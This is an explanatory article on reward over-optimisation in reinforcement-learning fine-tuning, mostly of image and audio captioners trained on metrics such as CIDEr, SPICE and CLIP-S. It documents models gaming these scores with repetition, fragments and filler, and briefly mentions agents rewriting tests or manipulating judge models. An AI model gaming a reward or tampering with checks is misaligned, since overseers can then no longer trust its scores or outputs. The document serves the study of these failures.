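# Reward over-optimisation in reinforcement learning fine-tuning: how pushing one metric degrades the others

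## Training a text model on a score

Reward over-optimisation can occur when developers train a machine-learning model to raise a numerical score. The score rises, but past some point the model's output gets worse by other measures. Text models usually start to produce repeated words, broken grammar, padding or invented detail. This happens because the score captures only part of what people want from a text, and training reinforces any change that raises the score, even if it makes the text worse for readers.

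Much of the clearest evidence comes from image captioning, where researchers have several automatic metrics and can train a model on one and score it on the others. Commercial chatbots undergo the same kind of training. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes current practice in the final stages of building a language model as supervised training on example answers, then training on human preferences, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

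### Imitation, then reinforcement

A text model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far and any other input, such as an image. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the probability of the whole text. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over the texts it could write, which in reinforcement learning is called a policy.

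Training begins with imitation. The developer adjusts the model's parameters θ so that texts written by people become as probable as possible, which means minimising

L(θ) = −Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the words of a human text. This is maximum-likelihood training.

*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) gives two reasons not to train a text model by imitation alone. The first is exposure bias. During imitation, the model always predicts the next word from a beginning that a person wrote, but in use it has to continue its own words. One odd choice puts it in a position that its training never covered, so errors accumulate. The second reason is that imitation training scores single words, whereas researchers judge the finished text with a metric such as BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with human references.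 Ordinary training cannot optimise BLEU directly because it depends on knowing how the score responds to a tiny change in the parameters. A text is a series of discrete choices, so its BLEU score stays the same until a word changes and then jumps, which means the metric is not differentiable.

Reinforcement learning deals with both problems. The model writes a complete text, a program scores it, and training makes that text more or less probable according to the score. Anything that returns a number can serve as the reward.

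The imitation stage is still necessary. With a vocabulary of some 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, a model that starts by choosing words at random almost never writes anything worth reinforcing, and Ranzato and colleagues never got such a run to converge in reasonable time. Reinforcement learning therefore starts from a model that already writes passably and moves it away from that starting point. The model's fluency comes from imitation, and a reward that does not measure fluency does nothing to preserve it.

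### The policy gradient and its baseline

The usual method descends from REINFORCE, an algorithm of 1992. The model samples a text w, the program returns its reward r(w), and the parameters move as follows:

change in θ ∝ (r(w) − b) × ∇ log p(w)

The last factor, ∇ log p(w), is the direction the parameters must move in to make the text w more probable. The factor before it, the advantage, sets the size and sign of the step. The step makes a text more probable if its reward is above the baseline, b, and less probable if its reward is below it.

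Without a baseline b, training would push up the probability of every sampled text with a positive score, though more strongly for good texts than for bad ones, and the updates would be very noisy. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) gives a short proof that subtracting b from the score does not change the average update. The average contribution of b is b times the gradient of the sum of all the texts' probabilities, which is zero because that sum is always one. The proof holds for any b that does not depend on the sampled text.

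The basic form of the method applies the same advantage to every word of the text. If a caption names the right objects but ends in a clumsy phrase, and still scores above the baseline, training makes the clumsy phrase more probable along with the rest.

Algorithms differ in where they get b. Self-critical sequence training (SCST), the method of Rennie and colleagues, uses the score of the model's default caption, produced by taking the most probable word at every step. A sampled caption has a positive advantage only if it scores higher than this default. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of outputs for the same prompt (64 in that work), subtracts the group's mean score from each score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *OR Else* (2026) notes that DeepSeek later applied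 group-relative training at larger scale to its reasoning model R1.

Suppose a model samples three captions for one photograph, with scores of 50, 90 and 100, while its default caption scores 95. The group mean is 80 and the standard deviation is 21.6.

| Caption | Score | SCST advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | −45 | −1.39 |
| B | 90 | −5 | +0.46 |
| C | 100 | +5 | +0.93 |

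SCST makes caption B less probable because the model's default caption scores higher, while GRPO makes it more probable because it scores above the group's average. The division also removes the scale of the rewards. Scores of 5, 9 and 10 would give the same GRPO advantages, so small differences in reward can affect training as much as large ones.

The reward is not always the cause when a model's outputs grow longer after GRPO training. GRPO's original formula divides each output's contribution by the number of tokens in it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this introduces a length bias, which may explain part of the lengthening seen in DeepSeek's reasoning models.

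### Proxy reward, over-optimisation and reward hacking

No program can compute how good a caption or an answer is, so developers train on a proxy reward, a number that stands in for the quality people want. The proxy may be a formula such as BLEU, a sum of several reward terms, or the output of a reward model, which is a network trained on human choices between pairs of answers to predict which one people would prefer. Over-optimisation is training past the point where a higher proxy reward still means better text. In extreme cases, it produces degenerate solutions, outputs that score high but are plainly bad, such as a caption that repeats one phrase. To find out which reward term is responsible, researchers run an ablation, in which they train the model again without a given term, or on that term alone, and hold everything else fixed.

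A common precaution is to limit how far the policy may move from its starting point. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To estimate it, one samples texts from the trained policy, takes for each the logarithm of its probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the starting model, and averages. The result is zero if the two models are identical. If every text the trained policy writes is twice as probable as it was at the start, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. Developers then maximise

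expected reward − β × KL divergence

where β sets the price of moving away. *DeepSeekMath* describes a KL penalty as the standard approach to over-optimisation of a reward model, and its own training used a β of 0.04. SCST as Rennie and colleagues defined it has no such term. The penalty measures distance only, so a harmful change and a useful one can cost the same.

Reward hacking is a broader term than over-optimisation. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, use it for a range that runs from exploiting surface features such as length and flattery, through inventing reasoning behind a correct final answer and manipulating a model that acts as judge, to tampering, such as when a coding agent rewrites the tests meant to check its code. They list over-optimisation among several closely related names for the whole phenomenon. The narrower sense is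 worth keeping separate because the problems need different fixes. If an agent rewrites its tests, the developer can respond by locking them away. In over-optimisation, the scoring program runs exactly as intended on text the model really wrote, and the text is still poor, so fixing bugs does not help.

### What the metrics measure

Most captioning metrics are reference-based, meaning they compare a caption with reference captions, usually written by people for the same image. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) gives the formulas for the four oldest of these metrics. COCO is a large collection of photographs, most with five human-written captions, and became the field's main benchmark.

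BLEU, a metric from machine translation, measures the share of a candidate's one- to four-word sequences that also occur in the references, with a deduction for candidates that are too short. It does not count synonyms as matches and works badly on single sentences, where four-word matches are rare.

METEOR aligns the words of a candidate text with those of a reference and counts synonyms, paraphrases and different endings of the same word as matches. It combines precision (how much of the candidate matches) with recall (how much of the reference the candidate covers) and reduces the score when the matches are scattered. A true detail that no reference mentions still lowers the precision.

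ROUGE is a family of metrics for summaries. ROUGE-2 is the share of the reference's two-word sequences that appear in the candidate, so superfluous words don't lower the score. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed, and weights recall more heavily than precision. Neither metric gives credit for synonyms.

CIDEr also compares sequences of up to four words, but weights each by its rarity across the collection, so "giraffe" counts for more than "standing". It doesn't directly test whether a sentence is grammatical or true to the image. Chen and colleagues adopted CIDEr-D, a variant with clipping and a length penalty, to guard against sentences that score high but that people judge poor. Papers often report CIDEr multiplied by 100.

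SPICE breaks each text down into objects, attributes and relations and measures how much the two texts' sets overlap. Anderson, Fernando and colleagues introduced it in *SPICE* (2016) because shared word sequences are a poor guide to meaning. They give the example of a caption about a girl on a tennis court and another about a giraffe in a field, which older metrics score as similar because both contain "standing on top of a". SPICE largely ignores fluency, and they warned that a model could exploit this by listing objects and relations without regard for grammar.

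CLIP-S, or CLIPScore, rates an image caption without comparing it to reference captions. It uses CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image–caption pairs from the web, to turn the image and the caption into vectors. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) defines the score as 2.5 times the cosine similarity of the two vectors, with negative values set to zero. The formula has no term for grammar. The score can also miss small factual errors. When a correct caption was paired with a copy that had one noun phrase wrong, CLIP-S ranked the correct one higher in 87.2% of pairs. It is also weaker than reference-based metrics on news captions, which depend on knowledge from outside the picture.

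### Reading a table of rewards and metrics

Experiments on over-optimisation typically end in a table with one row for each training reward and one column for each evaluation metric. The headline-writing experiment of Ranzato and colleagues gives a small one:

| Training | ROUGE-2 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 13.01 | 8.16 |
| Reinforcement on ROUGE-2 | 16.22 | 5.80 |
| Reinforcement on BLEU | 15.1 | 9.32 |

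Each metric is best in the model trained on it, which is expected and is little evidence of quality. It is more informative to compare the other metrics with the imitation row, which is the starting point. Training on BLEU also raised ROUGE-2, but training on ROUGE-2 lowered BLEU. A likely explanation is that ROUGE-2 ignores surplus words while BLEU penalises them, so stuffing a headline with likely word pairs raises ROUGE-2 and lowers BLEU.

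Still, a fall in one metric does not prove that the text got worse. Chen and colleagues scored new human-written captions against five references per image. The captions got 0.217 on BLEU-4 (BLEU with sequences of up to four words) and 0.854 on CIDEr-D, well below the 0.352 and 1.147 that SCST-trained models later reached on the same server. A model that began to write like a person could therefore lose points on both metrics. With 40 references per image, the human BLEU-4 score rose to 0.471, so the low score reflects the small number of references more than the quality of the writing.

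Metrics can also favour captions that readers find less detailed. Anderson and colleagues compared metric scores with human ratings for 15 captioning systems and a set of human captions. BLEU-4 had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of captions that raters found at least as good as a person's, and a negative correlation (−0.63) with how detailed they found the captions. A drop in BLEU-4 may therefore simply accompany more detailed description. It is a sign of damage if metrics with different weaknesses also fall, if human raters prefer the earlier model, or if the samples contain repeated words and broken sentences.

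## Captioners trained to match reference captions

In 2016, a group at IBM and another at Oxford and Google each trained image captioners on several reference-based metrics and compared the results. Training on CIDEr alone improved every metric in IBM's comparison, while training on SPICE alone made the Oxford and Google captioner repeat the same phrases until it hit the length limit. Both groups used COCO photographs and similar networks, so the choice of metric probably explains most of the difference.

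### One model for each metric

Rennie and colleagues at IBM took a captioner already trained to imitate the reference captions of 113,287 photographs and trained it further with SCST, which rewards a sampled caption for scoring higher than the model's default one. They trained four models this way, each with a different metric as its only reward, and scored each model on all four metrics using 5,000 test photographs.

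| Training | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 90.9 | 28.6 | 52.3 | 24.1 |
| Imitation only, with beam search | 94.0 | 29.6 | 52.6 | 25.2 |
| Reinforcement on CIDEr | 106.3 | 31.9 | 54.3 | 25.5 |
| Reinforcement on BLEU | 94.4 | 33.2 | 53.9 | 24.6 |
| Reinforcement on ROUGE-L | 97.7 | 31.6 | 55.4 | 24.5 |
| Reinforcement on METEOR | 80.5 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 25.9 |

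Training on METEOR raised METEOR from 24.1 to 25.9 but lowered the other three metrics, with CIDEr falling from 90.9 to 80.5. Training on CIDEr raised all four metrics, including METEOR, which reached 25.5. The METEOR-trained model therefore scored only 0.4 points higher on METEOR than the CIDEr-trained model, and 25.8 points lower on CIDEr.

Compared with the first row, training on either BLEU or ROUGE-L also raised the other three metrics. The beam-search row is a stricter comparison, because beam search improves the imitation model without further training. It keeps several of the most probable partial captions at each step instead of only one. Rennie and colleagues found that it barely helped models trained by reinforcement learning. Compared with the beam-search row, the models trained on BLEU and ROUGE-L score lower on METEOR, and only the CIDEr-trained model scores higher on every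 metric. Training on several metrics at once did no better overall than training on CIDEr alone. The result also held for the group's stronger captioners, which focus on different regions of the photograph as they generate a caption.

Optimising one metric does not always hurt the others. BLEU, ROUGE-L and CIDEr all reward words in the right order, which may be why improving one tends to improve the other two. METEOR mostly aligns individual words, so a model can raise its METEOR score without producing the phrases that the other metrics reward.

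A later storytelling experiment shows what METEOR-trained text looks like. In *No Metrics Are Perfect*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained a model to write a short story about five photographs from an album. With METEOR as the reward, the average METEOR score reached 40.2, compared with about 35 for their other models, but the remaining metrics fell badly. The sample they printed begins "We had a great time to have a lot of the" and continues in the same way. Words like "the", "to" and "of" occur in almost any reference story, so they count as matches whatever the photographs show. METEOR deducts points for scattered matches, but the deduction was too small to prevent this.

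In storytelling, many relevant and coherent stories scored nearly zero on CIDEr and BLEU, because two people can write quite different stories about the same photo album. If every sampled story scores near zero, the advantages are near zero too, and the model learns very little. CIDEr works as a reward on COCO partly because people describe a single photograph in similar words.

### The safeguards in CIDEr, and a gap in them

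The designers of CIDEr expected attempts to game it. In *CIDEr* (2014) they reported that the basic formula sometimes gave higher scores to long sentences that repeated words likely to match. They responded with CIDEr-D, the variant that Rennie and colleagues used as their reward. It multiplies the similarity between a caption and a reference by

exp(−d² / 72)

where d is the difference in length, in words. A caption that is three words too long or too short keeps 88% of its score, and one that is twelve words off keeps 14%. A length penalty alone would invite a model to repeat promising words until it reached the right length, so CIDEr-D also clips the counts. A phrase earns no credit beyond the number of times the reference contains it. CIDEr-D also dropped stemming, the step that treats "dog" and "dogs" as the same word, so a wrong ending no longer counts as a match.

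These safeguards did not stop the model from leaving sentences unfinished. In an appendix, Rennie and colleagues described runs in which most of the gain in CIDEr came from fragments such as "with a" and "and a" at the end of captions, which match some part of almost any set of references. The fragments appeared because the reward code in these runs did not count the end token, which marks the end of a sentence, as a word. Once the code counted it, the model was rewarded for ending captions in the right place, and the fragments disappeared.

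Other laboratories made the same omission for years. Hu, Cavicchioli and Capotondi (2023), in *A request for clarity over the End of Sequence token*, inspected the code behind 25 captioning papers from 2018 to 2022. Eight left the end token out, twelve included it, and for five they could find no code. They then measured the effect by training the same model both ways, from four different random starting points:

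| Reward during training | Average CIDEr-D on test images | Captions ending in a fragment |
|---|---|---|
| End token counted | 128.9 | none reported |
| End token left out | 130.9 | 49.6% |
| End token left out, fragments deleted before scoring | 127.3 | none |

The model scored two points higher than the standard model, even though half its captions were visibly broken. After the researchers deleted the fragments, its score fell below the standard model's, so the rest of the text had also got slightly worse. Two points was a significant margin in this field. Hu and colleagues give the best results of 2019 and 2020 as 129.6 and 131.4. When they removed the end token from the reward of AoANet, the 2019 leader, its score on the test images rose by 3.4 points. A research group that scored its captions correctly could therefore rank below one that did not.

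### SPICE as the only reward

The Oxford and Google group had good reason to try SPICE as a reward. When Anderson and colleagues compared metrics with human ratings, SPICE had a correlation of 0.88 with the share of captions that raters found at least as good as a person's, against 0.53 for METEOR and 0.43 for CIDEr. However, the metric that correlates best with human ratings is not necessarily the best reward.

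Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Optimization of image description metrics using policy gradient methods*, trained a captioner on it. Their algorithm was finer-grained than SCST. It scored each word by completing the caption several times from that word onwards and averaging the scores, so a clumsy phrase did not automatically get credit for the rest of the sentence.

The captions still became long and repetitive. For a photograph of a fire truck, the imitation model's caption described a red and white bus driving down the street, which is wrong but readable. The SPICE-trained model's caption has the same error and also contains the stretch "with a bus on the street with a bus on the street". Liu and colleagues printed five captions from this model. Each is exactly 30 words long, the length at which they cut off all output, and most break off mid-phrase, so the model had apparently stopped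 ending its sentences. They published no metric scores for it and left it out of their human evaluation, so the evidence for this case is the samples and their remark that such captions were typical.

The SPICE formula explains much of this. A parser extracts objects, attributes and relations as tuples, such as (bus), (bus, red) and (bus, on, street), and pools those from all the reference captions of the photograph. If the caption yields c tuples, the references yield r, and m of them match, then

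SPICE = 2m / (c + r)

The formula has no term for grammar, although the sentence must be grammatical enough to parse. It does not penalise repetition either. The tuples form a set, and Anderson and colleagues chose not to represent several objects of the same kind separately, so a second "bus on the street" does not change m or c.

SPICE rewards longer captions because the pooled references contain many tuples and a short caption covers few of them. Suppose the references yield 20 tuples. A short caption with four tuples, all correct, scores 8/24, or 0.33. A rambling one with eight tuples, two of them wrong, scores 12/28, or 0.43. Adding a tuple raises the expected score whenever its chance of matching is greater than half the current score. Captioners trained on COCO typically score about 0.2 on SPICE, so adding a tuple with a little more than a one in ten chance of matching raises their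 expected score. Another of the printed samples fits this explanation. The photograph shows a blue umbrella beside a field, and the SPICE-trained model added a person and a kite that none of the five reference captions mentions.

Anderson and colleagues partly foresaw this. They wrote that SPICE assumes captions are well formed, and suggested adding a fluency measure where they are not. The assumption was reasonable for the systems they compared, which had learned to write from human captions, but training on SPICE removed the pressure to produce well-formed captions.

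### Good captions and high scores

A metric used as a reward has to give high scores to captions that people consider good and not to those they consider bad. SPICE recognises good captions fairly well, but it can also give high scores to strings of repeated phrases. Correlation studies provide little evidence about how a metric scores new kinds of bad text, because they use captions from existing systems, and training can produce text that no earlier system would have written.

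The 2016 figures suggest that a metric can agree well with human judgement and still be a poor reward. Of the metrics Anderson and colleagues tested, SPICE and METEOR had the highest correlations with human judgement, but they were the two that did damage when used as the only reward. CIDEr, ROUGE-L and BLEU-4 had lower correlations (0.43, 0.15 and 0.05) and did little or no damage. Five metrics tested in two laboratories are too few to establish a rule. A plausible explanation for the pattern is that SPICE and METEOR depend less on exact wording in order to measure meaning more closely, and the need to match exact wording had kept the sentences grammatical.

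To keep the detail that SPICE encourages, Liu and colleagues added CIDEr to it with equal weight and called the sum SPIDEr. On the usual scales, CIDEr was about 1.0 for their models and SPICE about 0.2, so CIDEr made up most of the total. Training on SPIDEr removed the repetition, and the new model's caption for the fire truck was "a red fire truck is on a city street".

They compared SPIDEr with a mixture of the older metrics, a weighted sum of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE. The official COCO server gave these scores:

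| Training | CIDEr-D | METEOR | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.947 | 0.251 | 0.531 | 0.294 |
| Older metrics, mixed | 1.013 | 0.257 | 0.550 | 0.332 |
| SPIDEr | 1.000 | 0.251 | 0.544 | 0.322 |

The older mixture scored higher than SPIDEr on every metric the server reported, including BLEU computed on shorter word sequences, but human raters preferred SPIDEr. Liu and colleagues generated captions for 492 test photographs and had three raters judge each one as bad, okay, good or excellent. A majority rated 38% of the imitation model's captions above "bad". All the models trained by reinforcement learning did significantly better than that, and SPIDEr led the older mixture by 4 percentage points (p = 0.014). Human-written captions for a separate set of 505 photographs reached 87%.

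Four points correspond to about 20 photographs, so SPIDEr's advantage over the older mixture is small. The improvement over imitation is better supported, and it shows that training on these metrics made captions better for readers as well as raising their scores. But a higher score did not reliably predict which trained model people would like best. Liu and colleagues also built a version of the SPIDEr model that took an image-tagging system's output as extra input. Its CIDEr-D score rose from 1.000 to 1.042, but raters liked its captions slightly less, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

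### CIDEr with longer descriptions

CIDEr became the standard reward for captioning, and researchers applied it to other kinds of data. COCO captions are short and uniform, averaging 10.5 words with a standard deviation of 2.2, and most photographs have five. In *CIDEr-R*, dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2021) worked with #PraCegoVer, a collection of Instagram posts in which people describe their pictures in Portuguese for blind readers. Each picture has one description, and in the part of the collection they trained on, descriptions average 37.8 words with a standard deviation of 26.8.

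AoANet, trained on CIDEr-D with SCST, learned to pad its captions. One caption describes an aerial photograph with the word for "aerial" three times in a row and then mentions houses repeatedly. Padding raises the score because CIDEr-D's length penalty depends on the absolute difference in word count between a caption and its reference. An accurate 18-word description of a picture whose reference has 38 words keeps less than half a per cent of its score. Because of clipping, the repeated words earn no extra matches, but they bring the caption up to the reference's length, which raises the score far more than the repetition lowers it.

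Instagram captions are noisy and full of names, and the model did badly on them by every measure, so the padding might have had other causes. An experiment on COCO photographs is more convincing. The researchers kept only the longest reference for each photograph and dropped those of middling length, which raised the average reference length to 13.7 words. A model trained on this subset described a cat looking at its reflection as "a black and white cat sitting in a mirror looking in a mirror". This modest change in the references brought back some repetition, though the only evidence is a few sample captions.

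The same researchers tested the metrics on nonsense. They wrote a string beginning "A bird sitting on the on on on cat and a dog" and scored it against a reference about a bird, a cow and a dog. It scored 201.1 on CIDEr-D, while a correct description of the scene in different words scored 7.5. The nonsense also scored higher on SPICE, by 15.4 to 10.5. CIDEr-D can therefore also give bad text a high score, so its good record on COCO cannot be due to an ability to detect bad sentences. It is more likely due to the fact that a fluent model with five short references to match can raise its score most easily by using common phrases.

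The CIDEr-R metric makes the length penalty relative to the length of the reference and adds a penalty for repeated words. Using it as the reward on the single-reference subset gave a higher SPICE score than using CIDEr-D (23.5 against 22.7), but lower METEOR and BLEU-4 scores. On ordinary COCO data, which has the short captions CIDEr-D was designed for, all three scores were lower with CIDEr-R.

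### An audio captioner whose scores all rose

In the METEOR case, the falling CIDEr column was a warning. A system for describing sounds gave no such warning. Mei, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *An Encoder-Decoder Based Audio Captioning System with Transfer and Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on Clotho, a collection of recordings lasting 15 to 30 seconds, each with five human captions of 8 to 20 words. After imitation, they used SCST to raise CIDEr. An ablation compared the model before and after this step:

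| Metric | Imitation only | Reinforcement on CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.564 | 0.639 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.171 | 0.174 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.383 | 0.401 |
| METEOR | 0.172 | 0.186 |
| CIDEr | 0.421 | 0.452 |
| SPICE | 0.120 | 0.131 |
| SPIDEr | 0.270 | 0.292 |

Every metric rose, including SPICE, whose weaknesses are quite different from CIDEr's. A version of the system also trained on a larger collection of recordings came third in that year's international audio captioning competition.

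Reinforcement also changed the captions in a way that the table's columns don't show. Before it, the model used the phrase "in the background" for 155 of the 1,045 evaluation clips, and afterwards for 765. Human annotators used it for only 302, counting every clip where at least one of the five human captions contained it. The model often added the phrase to an unfinished sentence. For a recording that the imitation model had described as a machine running at a constant rate, it wrote "a machine is running and a in the background". Other captions were repetitive, such as one that described a guitar being played on a guitar.

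Elhagry and Kadaoui (2021), in *A Thorough Review on Recent Deep Learning Methodologies for Image Captioning*, describe the same behaviour in image captioners trained on CIDEr, with the example "a little girl holding a cat in a of a". CIDEr penalises captions that are too short and gives common phrases little weight, so a model can lengthen a short caption with common phrases without lowering the score much. The weight of "in the background" supports this explanation. CIDEr weights a phrase by the logarithm of the total number of clips divided by the number whose references contain it. In the evaluation captions, this weight is 1.2 for "in the background" and 7.0 for a phrase that occurs with only one clip. Adding "in the background" therefore barely lowers the score when it is wrong, and it is right fairly often. Counting the end token in the reward would probably not have prevented this,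 because a human caption can also end with "in the background".

The one hint in the table is that the model matched many more of the right words but hardly any more of the right phrases. BLEU-1, which counts single words, rose by 13%, while BLEU-4, which needs four matching words in a row, rose by less than 2%. Mei and colleagues selected the printed examples and did not ask people to rate the captions, so it is uncertain how much worse the text became overall. However, the count of "in the background" covers the whole evaluation set, and they found it by reading what the model wrote.

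## Captioners trained on CLIP similarity alone

A reference-based metric can only reward what people chose to mention in the reference captions. In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022), Cho, Yoon and colleagues therefore trained a captioner on CLIP-S, which compares the caption with the image itself. CLIP-S rose from 0.758 to 0.860, and the captions became about twice as effective for retrieving their own photograph from the test images. But CIDEr fell from 110.3 to 11.2, and captions began to end in strings such as "motion position area". They also trained the same starting model on three other rewards, so the damage can be traced to the CLIP-S reward.

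### Why they left out the references

COCO's reference captions usually name only the most prominent objects in a photograph. A captioner trained to match them learns to write captions like "a group of people riding bikes down a city street", which fits many photographs. Cho and colleagues wanted captions for image search and for people with visual impairments, and both uses depend on the details that distinguish one picture from others. Earlier groups had rewarded captions from which a retrieval model could find the right photograph, but they combined this reward with a reference-based metric, and the two needed careful balancing to keep training stable.

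For an image I and a caption c, the new reward was

CLIP-S(I, c) = 2.5 × max(cos(v(I), t(c)), 0)

where v(I) is the vector from CLIP's image encoder and t(c) the vector from its text encoder. Hessel and colleagues found that the cosine for real captions runs from about 0 to 0.4, and chose the factor 2.5 to stretch this to roughly 0 to 1. A gain of 0.1 in CLIP-S is therefore a change of only 0.04 in the cosine.

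CLIP-S looked like a promising reward because it tracked expert ratings of captions better than older metrics did. Hessel and colleagues measured a rank correlation with the ratings of 0.512 for CLIP-S, against 0.449 for SPICE and 0.439 for CIDEr, even though those two metrics also use reference captions. As with SPICE, though, we can infer little from such a correlation about the text that a model trained on the metric will produce.

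CLIP similarity may be a poor measure of grammar because of how CLIP is trained. Training raises the similarity of matching images and captions and lowers the similarity of mismatched ones. Picking the right caption depends mainly on its content, and grammar hardly helps, since the wrong captions are on average as well formed as the right one. Cho and colleagues likewise attribute the broken grammar they found to CLIP never having been trained as a language model.

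### Five ways of training one captioner

The captioner is a transformer with six encoder and six decoder layers, and its image features come from a version of CLIP built on the ResNet-50 network. The group trained it on COCO by imitation for 15 epochs (passes through the training data) and then by reinforcement learning for another 25. According to the project's instructions, as reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, every reinforcement run starts from the same imitation checkpoint, so the imitation row in the table below shows the starting point for all the others.

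The reinforcement stage used SCST, except that it compared the default caption's reward with that of a caption found by beam search rather than by random sampling. Like the original SCST, this version has no KL penalty, so nothing in this stage rewards the model for staying close to the text it had learned to imitate.

| Training | CLIP-S | Retrieval | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | BERT-S |
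|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.758 | 21.8 | 110.3 | 32.5 | 27.2 | 55.2 | 0.937 |
| Reinforcement on CIDEr | 0.759 | 20.9 | 124.9 | 38.2 | 28.7 | 58.5 | 0.942 |
| Reinforcement on CLIP-S | 0.860 | 42.5 | 11.2 | 6.2 | 18.7 | 31.6 | 0.882 |
| Reinforcement on CIDEr + CLIP-S | 0.772 | 24.4 | 124.6 | 37.7 | 28.8 | 58.3 | 0.941 |
| Reinforcement on CLIP-S + grammar | 0.793 | 35.8 | 71.0 | 16.9 | 24.9 | 47.3 | 0.924 |

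Retrieval is the percentage of captions for which CLIP ranks the right photograph first among the test images. Cho and colleagues also counted how often the right photograph ranked in the top five or ten, but *Guiding Image Captioning Models Toward More Specific Captions* (2023) found that those figures correlate so closely with the first (0.99 and 0.98) that one column is enough. BERT-S compares a caption with the references using word vectors from a language model, so a paraphrase can still earn credit.

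Training on CIDEr raised all five reference-based metrics in the table, left CLIP-S unchanged, and slightly lowered retrieval performance. The captions matched the references better without becoming more distinctive, which supports the group's criticism of references.

Training on CLIP-S alone had the opposite effect, raising retrieval to 42.5% and lowering all five reference-based metrics. Human reference captions reached 29.5% on the same retrieval test. CIDEr fell by 90% and BLEU-4 by 81%, but METEOR fell by only 31%. METEOR focuses on single words, so this pattern suggests that the captions kept many of the right words but lost the phrases around them.

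Each row comes from a single training run, but Cho and colleagues saw no meaningful variation between runs in early experiments, and differences this large are unlikely to come from the random starting point. A more important limit is that the table has scores only for finished models, so we don't know when the captions began to break down, or whether stopping after a few epochs would have kept some of the extra detail and avoided most of the damage.

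One metric that uses references, RefCLIP-S, rose from 1.12 to 1.17. Hessel and colleagues proposed it alongside CLIP-S. It is the harmonic mean of CLIP-S and the caption's similarity to the closest reference, also measured by CLIP. The project's scoring code, copied as *clip model* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, multiplies both parts by 2.5, so the score can exceed 1. The averages imply that the cosine between the captions and their closest references fell from about 0.86 to about 0.73. The harmonic mean depends mostly on the smaller of its two parts, here CLIP-S, so the rise in the reward hid the fall in the other part.

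Adding CIDEr to the CLIP-S reward prevented the collapse but also most of the gain in CLIP-S, which reached only 0.772. The mixture scored almost the same as CIDEr alone on every reference-based metric. Cho and colleagues do not state the mixture's weights in the paper, but a plain sum would explain the result, because CIDEr would dominate it. With CIDEr on its original scale, where 124.6 is 1.246, the model trained on the mixture averages 2.02 on the sum, while the model trained on CLIP-S alone averages only 0.97. A captioner would have to give up nearly 1.0 of CIDEr to gain 0.1 of CLIP-S. *L-CLIPScore* (2025), which uses a compressed version of CLIP as the reward, also reports that training on similarity alone fails and recommends mixing in a metric based on word sequences.

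### Captions that do not end

Cho and colleagues printed the CLIP-S-trained model's captions for seven photographs. The caption for an airport begins readably, with "several rows of planes parked outside a terminal window area with fog", but ends with "motion position area motionn". A picture of boats on a lake gets "a mountain horizon horizon area horizon ear motion". The caption for a dog beside a plate of food ends with the word "position" three times.

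All seven captions are 20 words long, while the CIDEr-trained model's captions for the same photographs have 9 to 11 words. Twenty was presumably the maximum length. If so, the CLIP-trained model had stopped ending its sentences, as the SPICE-trained captioner of 2016 apparently had. CLIP-S has no length penalty, so a model with nothing left to describe can still add words for any small gain in score.

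The words at the end of the captions have little to do with the photographs. The captions for an elephant enclosure and for a man cycling past a train both end in "motion stance ear stance". An ear is visible in the first picture, but "ear" also appears in the caption for a picture of boats. The most likely explanation is that these words move CLIP's text vector in a direction that increases its similarity to many photographs.

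Some of the added detail in the readable parts seems right. For a street scene with cyclists, the model mentions a restaurant, and one of the five references names a Burger King. Other details are doubtful. In two references, the plate in front of the dog holds broccoli, but the caption mentions macaroni and pasta twice each. The elephant caption includes a baby, although two references describe a lone elephant. The CIDEr-trained model also miscounted in that case, writing "two elephants", so the error is not unique to CLIP-S.

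### Repairing the grammar

The group's remedy was to teach CLIP's text encoder to recognise damaged captions, which it did with examples made from COCO's own references. A short program takes a reference caption and applies one of five operations, chosen at random:

- It copies a phrase of one to three words and inserts it again in up to three random places.
- It deletes a phrase of one to three words.
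- It inserts one to three random words from the vocabulary.
- It replaces one to three words with random ones.
- It shuffles the whole caption.

Next, the group attached a grammar head to the text encoder. This is a small two-layer network that takes the encoder's vector for a caption c and outputs g(c), the estimated probability that the caption is intact. For each example it minimises the usual loss for a yes-or-no prediction,

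−y log g(c) − (1 − y) log(1 − g(c))

where y is 1 for an original caption and 0 for a damaged one. The text encoder trained together with the head, on the sum of this loss and CLIP's original matching loss, while the image encoder stayed fixed. Without the matching loss, the text vectors could have drifted until they no longer corresponded to the image vectors.

The captioner then trained on a combined reward:

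R(I, c) = CLIP-S(I, c) + 2.0 × g(c)

A March 2023 revision of *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* reports the same results but puts the factor of 2 on CLIP-S instead of the grammar term, giving 2 × CLIP-S + g(c), so it is unclear which weighting produced the results. Under either formula, a caption can gain far more reward from the grammar term than from filler that raises CLIP-S. Training on CLIP-S alone raised it by 0.102. Going from a caption that the grammar head scores as certainly damaged to one it scores as certainly intact adds about twenty times as much reward as that increase under the first formula, and about five times as much under the second.

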